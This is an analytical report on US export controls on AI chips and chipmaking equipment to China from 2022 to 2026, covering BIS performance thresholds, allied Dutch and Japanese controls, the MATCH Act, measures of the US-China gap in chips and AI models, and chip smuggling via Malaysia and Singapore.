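The A100 and A800 can each do up to 19.5 trillion 64-bit operations per second, so about 5,100 of either would make a supercomputer under this definition. A Chinese company could therefore buy A800s freely for a small cluster, but a seller who knew that 5,100 of them were going into one room needed a licence. This was the only part of the chip rules that dealt with a buyer's total compute, although Sullivan's argument for a lead in AI depended on quantity as much as quality.

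The supercomputer limit was the easiest part of the controls to avoid. A seller needs a licence only if it knows what the chips are for, and Chinese companies often buy through server makers and distributors. The definition of a supercomputer also includes a maximum volume, so an engineer might avoid the limit by spreading the same machines over a larger building. BIS expected the supercomputer controls to produce no more than five additional licence applications a year. In April 2025 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argued that a Tencent facility and DeepSeek's main cluster were probably already in breach of the limit, as reported in Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. If the institute was right, the limit had not prevented either company from training a leading model.

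### A limit that does not rise by itself

BIS wrote 4,800 and 600 into the entry as fixed numbers. It could have used a sliding scale instead, such as a limit set at a quarter of the score of the best chip on sale. Fixed limits fit the aim of the largest possible lead because the gap between the limits and the best chips grows as chips improve. The A100 scored 1.04 times the 4,800 limit, the H100 scored 3.3 times, and the B200, which Nvidia began shipping in quantity in late 2024, scores about 7.5 times.

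The choice is weaker evidence of the new aim than it looks, because the old threshold for computers had no formula either. Presidents raised it at their discretion, and it still worked as a sliding scale. An observer can tell which policy a government is following only by waiting until a sliding scale would require a higher threshold and seeing whether officials raise it.

In 2022, leaving aside the A800, an official who still wanted to keep China a couple of generations behind would have chosen much the same limit as BIS did. The best Nvidia data-centre chip below both limits was the V100, two generations behind the H100, which Nvidia was about to start selling. The two policies would have led to different limits only with the B200. The A100 was then two generations behind, and an official following a sliding scale would have raised the limit just enough to allow it.

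BIS gave some signs in 2022 that it was more inclined to add restrictions than to raise the limit over time. It asked the public whether a "broader or different" control on these chips was warranted, but not how or when the limit should rise. At CNAS, Estevez said that "as technology moves, we're going to stay with it". He had just said "We're not done", so he was more likely promising further restrictions, though the phrase could also describe a limit that rises with the technology.

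### Whether the speech led to the rules

As soon as the rules came out, several analysts connected them with the speech. Martin Chorzempa, an economist who studies Chinese technology, said on ChinaTalk's *US-China Chip War with the Chip Avengers* that the signs of them went back to Sullivan's remarks. Another CSIS analysis called the rules a fundamental shift in the strategy behind export controls and quoted Sullivan to explain it. Both inferred the connection from the order of events and the similarity of the ideas.

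The letters to Nvidia and AMD make it very unlikely that the speech shaped the test. BIS had told Nvidia about both conditions and where the limits would lie three weeks before Sullivan spoke. *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2022) mentions neither the letters nor a coming rule on chips, although Nvidia had already made its letter public, so the speech was not an announcement in the usual sense either.

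The reasons that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published all concerned what China might do with the chips. BIS wrote that China was using advanced computing to make military decisions faster and more accurately, to run autonomous weapons and electronic warfare, to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and to monitor its citizens. It also cited an American intelligence assessment that China intended to at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade. BIS did not mention a lead of any size. A year later, its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) again explained the 2022 controls as a way to restrict China's military modernisation.

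Estevez gave a similar account in person three weeks after the rules came out. He called the rules "business as usual" and said they were part of the review of China policy he had announced in July. Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment asked whether officials had weighed the damage to China's economy, which might be greater than the damage to its military. Estevez replied that this could be a consideration but national security would override it. He said BIS's actions were "purely about national security".

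Some of this language has a legal explanation. BIS sent the letters under a provision that applies when there is an unacceptable risk of military use, according to Lowenstein Sandler, so it had to give a military reason. Its limits on Americans who help Chinese chip factories rest on powers over weapons of mass destruction. But BIS could also have mentioned leadership. In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Congress declared that national security requires the United States to maintain its leadership in science and technology, including "foundational technology". That is very close to Sullivan's wording, but BIS did not use it to justify the chip limits. Officials may have thought that talk of a lead would help China argue that the limits were really meant to hold it back.

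The design of the test is better evidence of what the officials wanted. Scientists who simulate nuclear explosions mostly need 64-bit numbers, and in that format the A100 scores only 1,248, about a quarter of the 4,800 limit. It exceeds the limit because of its speed on shorter numbers, which are useful mainly for AI. BIS wrote entry 3A090 to catch chips that are good at AI, and dealt with weapons simulation through the supercomputer limit, which it defined partly in 64-bit operations.

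BIS did not explain which military task requires a score of 4,800, and there is probably no such task. Both limits are at the level of the A100, then the best-known AI chip on the market, so officials seem to have derived them from the state of the art. Officials who wanted to preserve a lead in AI would do that, but so might officials who were worried about military AI in general, since nobody could say in 2022 how much computing it would need.

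The recollections of White House officials support the view that the aim was a lead over China. Chris McGuire has said that they thought it extremely important to be as far ahead as possible in AI, and the group around Tarun Chhabra had been planning chip controls since the presidential transition. But these accounts come from years later, when the officials had an interest in making the policy look coherent. Estevez spoke within weeks, but as the official who had to defend the rules in public. Both accounts can be true if the White House wanted a lead and BIS found the military grounds on which it could lawfully act.

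Allen's analysis gives another reason to think that the plan was complete before the speech. Critics complained in September that cutting off Nvidia would hand its Chinese customers to Chinese chip designers, who would use the revenue to catch up. Allen agreed that the letters to Nvidia and AMD would have made no sense on their own, but they made sense if the government also intended to stop those designers from having advanced chips made, as it did in October. He described the letters as a "partial disclosure" of a policy with several connected parts.

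Most likely, a few officials had wanted a large lead in computing since 2021, and both the rules and the speech resulted from that goal. If the speech affected any decision, it was more likely a later one, because an official who proposed raising the limit after September 2022 would have been contradicting the national security adviser.

### The revision of October 2023

On 17 October 2023 BIS removed the condition on transfer speed. A score of 4,800 was now enough by itself to require a licence, so the A800 and H800 needed licences like the chips they were based on. Nvidia told investors that the new rule also covered several other chips, including the RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card. Its score was above 4,800, but the 2022 test had not covered it because it has no fast link to other chips.

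Without the transfer condition, a company could get round the limit in a new way, by selling many small chips, each scoring less than 4,800, for the customer to connect. BIS therefore added a measure of density, the chip's score divided by its area in square millimetres. A chip with a density of at least 5.92 needs a licence once its score reaches 1,600.

The A100 has an area of 826 square millimetres and a density of about 6.04. If Nvidia had cut the design into three equal chips, each would have had the same density and scored 1,664, and BIS would have restricted all of them. Four equal chips would have avoided the restriction by scoring 1,248 each, but a customer would have needed four times as many chips and a way to connect them. BIS also created a lower band for less dense data-centre chips, mostly with scores between 2,400 and 4,800. Companies could ship these chips to China only after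 notifying the bureau. Nvidia designed its next chip for China, the H20, to score just below 2,400.

BIS also extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, according to Nvidia. Without this extension, Chinese companies might have obtained restricted chips through those countries.

The revision shows that officials did not think a slower link handicapped the chips enough. But it does not settle whether they were pursuing the largest possible lead, because a rule meant to keep China two generations behind would also have banned the H800. The V100, which remained legal, was two generations behind Nvidia's best chip. The revision also came a year after the A800 went on sale, and officials who put the lead above everything else would have acted sooner, since Chinese companies could buy A800s and H800s in large numbers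 during that year.

### The rule on worldwide sales

By January 2025, Nvidia was shipping the B200 in quantity. On 13 January, a week before Biden left office, BIS still kept the limit at 4,800 and extended the licence requirement to almost the whole world, in a rule called the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion.

Companies could still sell freely to 18 close allies and partners, while the near-ban on sales to China and other countries under American arms embargoes continued. For most other countries, BIS limited the total that companies could ship to each one through the end of 2027. It measured this total with the same score it used for single chips. The basic allowance was 790 million points per country, or about 50,000 H100s at 15,824 points each, and companies that met security conditions could get permission for more. The 2022 control-list entry had limited the quality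 of each chip. BIS now also counted how much compute each country had, which is closer to what matters for a lead in AI.

The framework did contain one limit that would rise automatically, which was on exports of the trained parameters of the most advanced AI models (the numbers a model learns during training). BIS exempted any model trained with less computing power than the most powerful model already published for anyone to download, so companies could have exported better models as the published ones improved. BIS could have tied the chip limit to the market in the same way, and its decision not to is the clearest evidence in these rules that it had given up the sliding scale for chips.

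The framework never took full effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it, the Trump administration announced it would withdraw the rule. The Commerce Department said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. The withdrawal dropped the national allowances and the limits on AI models, but left in place the limit of 4,800 on chips for China that BIS had set in 2022.

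## How the new aim shaped the limits on chipmaking equipment

Chinese companies that could not buy AI chips abroad could try to make them at home, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) limited chipmaking equipment in the same October 2022 rules. Most of these limits depend on what a factory makes. BIS treats a factory in China as advanced if it makes any of the following:

- logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or with "non-planar" transistors
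- DRAM with a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less
- NAND with 128 layers or more

A non-planar transistor rises above the surface of the silicon. The most common type, the FinFET, has a thin fin, and most manufacturers adopted it at 16 or 14 nanometres. A factory could rename its 14-nanometre process "17 nanometres", but its transistors would still have fins. Half-pitch is half the distance between neighbouring lines in the repeating pattern of a DRAM chip.

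Anyone who knowingly supplies an advanced factory needs a licence for any item under American jurisdiction, even a pump or spare part that other Chinese customers can buy freely. A seller who doesn't know what the factory makes still needs a licence for equipment, materials, software and technical information in the electronics part of the control list. BIS also listed a few machines that suppliers need a licence to send to any factory in China. Alan Estevez told CNAS that there were about 11 and that only American companies made them.

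Chinese-owned factories face a presumption of denial, while BIS reviews factories with American or friendly-country owners case by case, considering the level of technology, the customers and the owner's plans for complying. Samsung makes NAND in Xi'an and SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi, so without this exception the United States would have cut off factories belonging to an ally's largest chipmakers. The exception suggests that officials wanted a lead over Chinese companies rather than over everyone who makes chips in China.

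### American engineers and American parts

Chipmaking machines need regular servicing by their manufacturers, whose engineers often work inside the customer's factory. BIS therefore also restricted what "US persons", including American citizens and companies, could do for advanced factories in China. *Semiconductors and supercomputers* (2022), a guide to the rules by the law firm DLA Piper, lists shipping, arranging shipments and servicing among the activities that need a licence. The limit applied even when the machine was outside American jurisdiction, so an American engineer could no longer repair a wholly Japanese machine at such a factory without a licence.

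Estevez told CNAS that he wanted the rule to reach the people who made decisions and worked on the production lines, and that he "was not trying to go after the billing clerk". When a reporter asked how many Americans had left their jobs or the country because of the rule, he said he did not know.

BIS also required a licence to send anything to China for use in developing or producing chipmaking equipment or its parts. This applied even to items for making simple equipment that most Chinese factories could still import. Licence applications faced a presumption of denial, without the exception for foreign-owned factories. The rule restricted American parts for Chinese toolmakers no matter how far they were behind the state of the art, which is about as close as the rules come to a lead with no upper limit.

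Estevez, the head of BIS, connected this part of the rules with Sullivan's new aim. Asked whether the restrictions would encourage China to replace foreign technology, he said he wouldn't discount Chinese ingenuity and that BIS had stopped the parts to slow that effort down. He then cited Sullivan and said that "we're not trying to keep two generations ahead", but "just trying to keep ahead". BIS had published only military and human rights reasons for the rules, so his remarks are good evidence that he saw them as a way to keep a lead. They are weaker evidence that Sullivan's speech caused the rules, because Estevez spoke three weeks after their release.

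At the same event, Paul Scharre of CNAS asked whether the limit on AI chips would work as a sliding scale or stay where it was as chips improved. "We stand a floor, expect to be standing on that floor," Estevez replied. The grammar is odd, but he fairly clearly meant that the limit would stay where it was, which removes most of the doubt about his earlier promise to "stay with" the technology as it moved.

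### Allen's four chokepoints

In his October 2022 analysis for CSIS, Gregory Allen explained why BIS had to restrict chips, design, manufacturing and equipment together. Before the rules, Chinese designers of AI chips had few customers because Nvidia's chips were better, and without customers they could not afford to catch up. Leaving Nvidia also meant replacing CUDA, the Nvidia software that customers' programs relied on. A ban on Nvidia's chips alone would give these designers the customers they lacked, as critics had pointed out in September.

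Allen traced what the designers could do next and how the government had tried to stop them at each of four "chokepoints":

1. **AI chips.** Chinese data centres could no longer buy the best American chips, so they would turn to Chinese designers.
2. **Design software.** The 28 listed Chinese organisations could not buy American design software, and no foreign factory could make a high-end AI chip for any Chinese designer.
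3. **Chipmaking equipment.** A designer could still use a pirated copy of the software and a Chinese factory, so BIS denied those factories the machines they needed to make advanced chips.
4. **Parts for the equipment.** China could respond by building its own machines, so BIS denied its toolmakers American parts.

Allen thought the fourth was the most durable American advantage because, without the parts, Chinese toolmakers would have to reproduce about seven decades of work. He described the policy as "strangling with an intent to kill", and he approved of it.

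Allen's reasoning is convincing, but a ban on American machines gives Chinese toolmakers guaranteed customers, and a ban on American parts does the same for Chinese parts makers. The policy works as long as at least one of these steps is still beyond China. Allen was betting that China would take a very long time to learn to make the equipment and its parts. That was a reasonable forecast in 2022, but it depended on the progress of Chinese engineers, which BIS does not control.

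A sliding scale largely avoids this problem, because Chinese designers still have to compete with Nvidia's older chips if Nvidia can keep selling them in China. An official content with a two-generation lead can leave Chinese designers to face that competition, while one who wants the largest possible lead has to close all four routes and keep them closed.

### Whether the rules pushed China backwards

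Allen also wrote that the government had moved beyond keeping China two generations behind and was trying to "actively degrade" China's technology "below its current level". His main example was SMIC, which he said began mass-producing 14-nanometre chips in 2022, eight years after Intel did so in 2014. SMIC reported its first sales of these chips in late 2019, which would make the gap about five years. SMIC was well behind on either date, but BIS still cut off supplies to the line that made these chips. The ban included older equipment that less advanced Chinese factories could still buy.

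The table compares the October 2022 limits with a two-generation rule applied at the same time. The state of the art comes from manufacturers' descriptions of their products, and the third column counts back from it through their earlier generations.

| Type of chip | State of the art in 2022 | Two generations behind | Level that BIS treated as advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 5 nm | 10 nm | 16/14 nm or below |
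| DRAM | About 14 nm | About 17 nm | 18 nm or below |
| NAND | 232 layers | 128 layers | 128 layers or more |

In all three cases, BIS restricted factories at a level that a two-generation rule would have allowed. The difference is largest for logic chips. An official following the old practice would have kept approving machines for SMIC's 14-nanometre line, which was three generations behind, and could have approved them for 10 nanometres as well. If the official counted the first 3-nanometre chips, which Samsung had begun making that summer, as the state of the art, even 7 nanometres would have been acceptable. Estevez described chips of 28 nanometres and above as the ones China could still make freely. By the measure GAO used in 2002, 28 nanometres is about five generations behind 5 nanometres.

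The new aim therefore made a difference to equipment straight away, which it had not done to the first limits on AI chips.

The new limits on chipmaking equipment were stricter than the old practice, and their treatment of repairs is the best evidence that they were meant to do more than stop China from advancing. A Chinese company that had lawfully bought an A100 before October 2022 could generally still get it repaired and its software updated under exceptions that BIS left in place, but BIS allowed no such exceptions for advanced chip factories. If officials had wanted only to freeze SMIC at 14 nanometres, they could have let it maintain the machines it had. Allen expected that without American engineers and spare parts, SMIC's line and the most advanced factories of YMTC, China's leading maker of NAND, might have to slow down or stop.

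However, there was a practical reason not to supply the 14-nanometre line. A factory can make features finer than its machines can print in one pass by printing the pattern in several passes, although this costs more and produces more defective chips. The research firm TechInsights had reported in July 2022 that SMIC was already making a 7-nanometre chip for cryptocurrency mining. To keep SMIC from making more advanced chips, BIS might have had to block equipment for the 14-nanometre line too. Estevez said the purpose was to keep China from "advancing to the most advanced levels", which fits this explanation better than Allen's.

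The text of the rules does not show which of these the officials intended. They must have known that a factory without spare parts would probably get worse, so they were at least willing to set SMIC back. But they could not do it alone, because SMIC also had Dutch and Japanese machines, which non-American engineers could still service. Allen also noted that China had been buying far more equipment than it needed because it expected a ban.

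### Why the new aim needs allies more

Other countries had already weakened the old practice by selling what the United States refused to, and a fixed limit is even more vulnerable to such sales. Suppose that in 2022 the Netherlands and Japan had let China buy everything it needed to make 10-nanometre chips. A two-generation rule would have allowed the same sales, so the United States would have lost nothing. Under the October limits, those sales would have brought China at least two generations closer than Washington wanted. If the allies had then kept to a sliding scale while the US limit stayed fixed, the gap between their limits would have grown by a generation roughly every two years.

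A fixed limit also gives foreign companies more reason to replace American products, because American toolmakers never return to the market for the restricted machines. Under a sliding scale, they return to the market for each kind of machine after a few years, so a foreign rival has only a short time to profit from a substitute. Estevez acknowledged to CNAS that ASML or Tokyo Electron could eventually develop the machines that only American companies made, but he expected to reach an agreement with their governments first.

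He called the American rules a "down payment", because allies had wanted the United States to show that it would bear some of the cost. As an incentive, he said BIS would not need to apply the foreign direct product rule to countries that adopted similar controls. He also said some governments were happy for the United States to be "the bad guy".

The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding in January 2023 but did not publish it. Japan added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its control list from 23 July. It did not name China, but it simplified licensing for exports to 42 other countries and territories. From 1 September, the Netherlands required licences to export ASML's newer immersion machines, the most advanced kind of deep ultraviolet (DUV) machine. ASML has never shipped its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines to China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls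 US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*).

These controls covered the main foreign suppliers but were narrower than the American ones. Neither country imposed a blanket ban on supplying advanced factories, or restricted its citizens as BIS had restricted Americans. The Dutch also left out some older immersion machines that could make 7-nanometre chips by printing in several passes. In October 2023, BIS extended American controls to those machines if they were going to advanced factories, and the Dutch government took over the licensing a year later.

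### The additions of December 2024

On 2 December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted 24 more types of equipment and three types of software, and added 140 organisations to the Entity List, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024). In *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), BIS still justified the restrictions mostly by citing Chinese military power. But it now also objected to China's effort to build an "independent and controllable" chip industry, partly because of the harm to American and allied "technology leadership", an argument it had not used to justify the 2022 limits.

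BIS had found that Chinese factories were still buying foreign machines that were made with American technology or contained chips made with it. It responded with two new versions of the foreign direct product rule. Because practically every chip factory uses some American equipment, BIS told exporters to assume that any machine of the relevant type containing even one chip could fall under the rule. By that reasoning, the United States could claim authority over almost every advanced chipmaking machine in the world.

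It then exempted most exports from certain friendly countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, whose governments could control the equipment themselves. The exemption did not cover South Korea, Taiwan or Singapore. The Biden administration had claimed the power to overrule Japan and the Netherlands, its two most important partners, but mostly chose not to use it. This is consistent with Sullivan's later account of why he preferred to negotiate.

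BIS also restricted stacks of high-bandwidth memory that can move more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of their area. A stack that moves 800 gigabytes per second and covers 110 square millimetres moves about 7.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. Every stack in production was above the limit, so BIS was trying to keep China from importing any of this memory rather than to keep it a generation or two behind.

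The limit applies to memory sold separately. If a manufacturer has packaged the memory with a processor, BIS looks at the processor's performance instead. Nvidia could therefore still sell China the H20 with high-bandwidth memory attached, while a Chinese company could not import the same memory for its own AI chip. BIS wrote that it wanted to slow China's attempts to make AI chips, so the memory limit applied Allen's argument to another part that Chinese designers needed.

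Two years after the first rules, BIS replaced the 18-nanometre limit for DRAM factories with two others. A factory now counts as advanced if its memory cells are smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres, or if its chips hold more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. Under the old definition, a factory could fit in more memory without making its lines any finer, by using a more compact cell or stacking the chips. BIS said it did not intend to change the present effect of the control, and the new cell-size limit is consistent with that. A standard DRAM cell takes up six times the square of the half-pitch, which at 18 nanometres is 1,944 square nanometres, or just over 0.0019 square micrometres.

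A company could also have an advanced factory next to an ordinary one and buy equipment for the ordinary one. BIS now told sellers to treat physically connected buildings as a single factory unless they could show otherwise. But it created an exception that let certain listed factories buy older equipment if they did not make advanced chips. The seller had to notify BIS 45 days before shipping and confirm every year that the factory was not using the equipment for advanced chips. Only one company qualified at first. Even with these additions, BIS was prepared to let China make older chips.

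### The dispute over allied controls in 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration kept most of these limits but treated others as negotiable. In May 2025 BIS told the main suppliers of chip design software that they needed licences to sell to China, and in July it withdrew the requirement as part of a trade agreement. In August it announced it would end the standing permissions that had let Samsung and SK Hynix equip their Chinese factories. BIS said it would license what the factories needed to keep running, but not what they needed to expand or upgrade. This would be milder than the treatment SMIC had received in 2022.

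In April 2026 members of both parties in Congress introduced the MATCH Act, which would press allies to adopt the American limits. The bill would stop adversaries from buying important chipmaking equipment "that they cannot build themselves", according to *Senators Kim and Ricketts Introduce MATCH Act* (2026) from Senator Andy Kim's office. That test would be stricter than either a sliding scale or a fixed threshold, because it could block the sale of a machine many generations old if Chinese companies had not learned to make one. The U.S. House of Representatives' draft of the bill, *MATCH Act* (2026), also states that toolmakers in adversary countries should not benefit from allied technology or parts. This would extend Allen's fourth chokepoint beyond the United States.

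The bill would give American agencies 60 days after it became law to identify the equipment and factories it covered, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. Allies would have 150 days to match the American restrictions. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment. The bill would cover more of ASML's DUV machines and, as Stanciuc reports, tighten the rules on servicing those already in China. The United States could then restrict factories that use Dutch machines, as it had tried to do in 2022 with factories that use American ones.

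Supporters also make a commercial argument. Senator Pete Ricketts, one of the bill's sponsors, said that American equipment controls were stronger than those of close allies and that this "puts American companies last". In the same statement, published by Baumgartner's office in *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, he complained that China used front companies to get around restrictions on particular buyers. Both points are sound, because a limit based on what a factory makes depends on the seller knowing what it makes, and the American lead doesn't grow when a sale moves from California to Japan.

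The Dutch have more to lose, with up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said that limiting sales would only push Chinese rivals to develop their own machines faster. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but critics made the same argument about Nvidia in September 2022.

European governments object mainly to how the United States would impose the controls. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise", and the EU's trade commissioner, Maros Sefcovic, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". Both remarks appear in *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), from People's Daily Online, a Chinese state outlet with its own reasons to publicize them. The Dutch were still willing to work with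 Washington. In June they had joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip supply chains (Martindale, *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance in key win*, 2026).

The MATCH Act had not become law by early December 2026. Its supporters were trying to attach it to the annual defence bill before Congress broke for the holidays, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026). A senior European official quoted in the report said the White House responded to the EU's objections only by saying that the bill was Congress's initiative.

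## Whether the controls widened the lead, and at what cost

The existing controls had produced mixed results when Congress debated stricter ones in late 2026. Since 2022 the United States and its partners have pulled further ahead of China in chip manufacturing, in the performance of their best AI chips, and probably in the amount of compute they produce. But the best Chinese AI models have stayed within a few months of the best American ones. The table gives an early figure and a recent one for each measure.

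| Measure | Early figure | Recent figure | Change in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing process | 5 nm, against 7 nm at SMIC (2022) | 2 nm, against 7 nm at SMIC (December 2025) | Grew from one generation to three |
| Best AI chip | Nvidia's about 1.2 times as fast as Huawei's (2020) | Five to eight times (June 2026) | Grew |
| Compute produced | Huawei at 5% of Nvidia (2025) | 4% (2026) | Probably grew |
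| Compute available for use | None comparable | About 6 to 1 (2026–27) | Unclear |
| Best AI model | China 130 days behind (January 2025) | 64 days behind (November 2026) | Shrank on this measure, but others disagree |

### Factories and chips

In December 2025 testimony published by CSIS, Allen told senators that SMIC might stay at 7 nanometres for years to come. By then TSMC had advanced to 3 nanometres and then to 2. SMIC has improved its process, and a Huawei phone chip from late 2025 was denser than its predecessors but still less dense than other companies' 5-nanometre chips.

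Many people thought the controls had failed when Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometre SMIC processor, in August 2023. But according to an article in War on the Rocks, an American security journal, SMIC could already make such chips when the controls began, so it was unrealistic to expect the company to go backwards, and the better test was how far the controls slowed it down. That test is fair if the controls were meant to hold China to a fixed limit. But Allen had thought that the government wanted to push China below its existing level. If he was right, the controls had failed, because SMIC was making a more difficult chip than in 2022, and in much larger numbers.

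SMIC's lack of progress also owes a lot to the first Trump administration's decision, made before Sullivan's speech, to block the sale of an EUV lithography machine to the company. Allen cited a report that SMIC had ordered the machine in April 2018. He thought Chinese chipmakers with such machines might now be at or near parity with the world's best. The growing gap in manufacturing is therefore better evidence that denying China this one indispensable machine worked than that BIS's October 2022 controls as a whole did.

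China can still make more chips without advancing a generation. Imran Khalid, in *The Chip War with China Is Failing* (2026), a commentary for Foreign Policy in Focus, wrote that Huawei was building factories in Shenzhen to make 7-nanometre chips on a commercial scale. SMIC's monthly capacity for all kinds of chips rose from about 1.02 million to 1.12 million wafers in the year to September 2026, according to Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. But *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of Cold War export controls and their lessons for China policy, cites reports of equipment shortages and low yields (the share of chips on a wafer that work) at Chinese chipmakers.

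Huawei has lost more ground in AI chips than SMIC has in manufacturing. In 2019 Huawei launched the Ascend 910, which TSMC made at 7 nanometres, a year before Nvidia had a 7-nanometre AI chip. Huawei advertised 256 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and Nvidia's A100 reached 312 trillion a year later. Then the United States cut Huawei off from TSMC. In June 2026 David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told Congress that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and might be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Huawei's latest chip, the Ascend 950PR, had been on sale for three months and lagged behind Nvidia's H100 from 2022.

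That puts Huawei more than three years behind. The Institute for Progress (IFP) expected Huawei to take until at least the end of 2027 to match Nvidia's H200, which started shipping in 2024. Both Feith and IFP favour strict controls, but their evidence includes Huawei's published plans. As with SMIC, the damaging decision came in 2020, before officials had announced any change of aim. The 2022 rules extended it from Huawei to every Chinese designer of high-end AI chips.

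In a study for CFR, Chris McGuire made deliberately generous assumptions about how many chips Huawei could produce. He assumed it would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, then two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even so, Huawei would produce only about 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The last figure depends heavily on Nvidia's plans. If Huawei makes five times as many chips in 2027 as in 2025, and they are no worse, the computing power it produces can fall from 5 to 2 percent of Nvidia's only if Nvidia's grows more than twelvefold in two years. The comparison also leaves out other Chinese companies that make AI chips.

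Chinese companies have far more compute than Huawei supplies, because they also use imported, smuggled and rented chips. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a study published by the research firm Rhodium Group on 2 December 2026, compares all the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms and finds a ratio of about six to one. The lead has grown only if that ratio was lower in 2022. It may well have been, because China could then still buy the same chips as everyone else. But American companies have also spent far more than Chinese ones on data centres since then, so the controls can't be the only cause of any increase.

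### AI models

The best Chinese models are mostly "open-weight", meaning anyone can download their trained parameters, while the best American ones are available only as a service. Several researchers track how far open-weight models trail the best models. That gap is a reasonable guide to China's position, although companies in both countries may have better unreleased models.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how many days before each open-weight model's release a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a common index. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, was 95 days behind at release, and Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when it came out on 4 November 2026. On this measure, Chinese companies have halved the gap in less than two years.

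The measured lag depends on the date chosen. By 3 December, Kimi's lag had grown from 64 days to 93 only because a month had passed without a better open-weight model. Averages avoid this problem. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated early on that the average lag was three months on its index of model ability. Its estimate for the period since January 2026 is four months, so the gap has grown slightly on that measure.

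The type of test matters even more. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, found a longer lag in cybersecurity, where the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on private tests. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably more reliable. The 17-benchmark analysis also found that the gap was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown since.

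Other measurements suggest that China is catching up. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses a general index and finds that open models' lag fell from nearly ten months in December 2024 to between two and three and a half months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measures the length of the tasks that models can complete. It finds that open models are about 4.4 months behind, but that their task length doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, though few such trends last that long.

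Chinese and business media usually give the gap as a percentage. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that Chinese models were 6 percent behind in June, compared with an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3 percent. These percentages are hard to interpret because the last few points on a test may be the hardest to gain. In Raschka's December figures, Kimi scored 8 percent below the best American model, and American companies had taken three months to make that gain.

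These estimates put China between two and ten months behind, with no clear trend since early 2025. The US lead in models has not grown the way its lead in chips has. Some Chinese analysts nevertheless expect the model lead to last. Xiang Ligang, a telecommunications expert, told the Global Times that the gap between the top models "could persist for quite some time" because large training clusters cost so much. He thought China could match or beat the United States in making affordable, widely used AI.

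Chinese developers have partly made up for their shortage of chips with better methods, as DeepSeek did. They can also learn from American models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Tao cites a CNBC report that limits on distillation and tighter access to Nvidia's chips could widen the gap through 2027. Some Chinese companies have also been using chips that the controls were meant to deny them.

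### Smuggled and rented chips

Trade statistics give a rough idea of the scale of the smuggling. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, another Epoch AI analysis, compares Chinese and Malaysian trade records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Allen gives the price of leading AI chips as $25,000 to $60,000, so the $3.2 billion difference would pay for between 53,000 and 128,000 of them, or somewhat fewer after allowing for the other parts of a server. The largest American training runs of the time used about 100,000 chips. Countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, but seldom by this much for a product that smugglers have good reason to hide.

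Malaysia began requiring permits for shipments of American AI chips in 2025. In October 2026 it announced that it had intercepted servers worth $12.2 million that were declared as electrical components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). That amount is less than half a percent of the discrepancy Juniewicz found.

Other companies bought chips without having to hide them. McGuire's *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes one of them, Megaspeed of Singapore, drawing largely on reporting by The New York Times. In October 2023 BIS stopped AI chip sales anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China. Three weeks later Megaspeed's ownership passed to a new Singapore company, and four days after that Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider. Megaspeed had no customers and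 ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. Yet Alibaba, the Chinese internet company, committed to becoming a major customer, lenders provided billions of dollars, and Megaspeed bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips without a licence.

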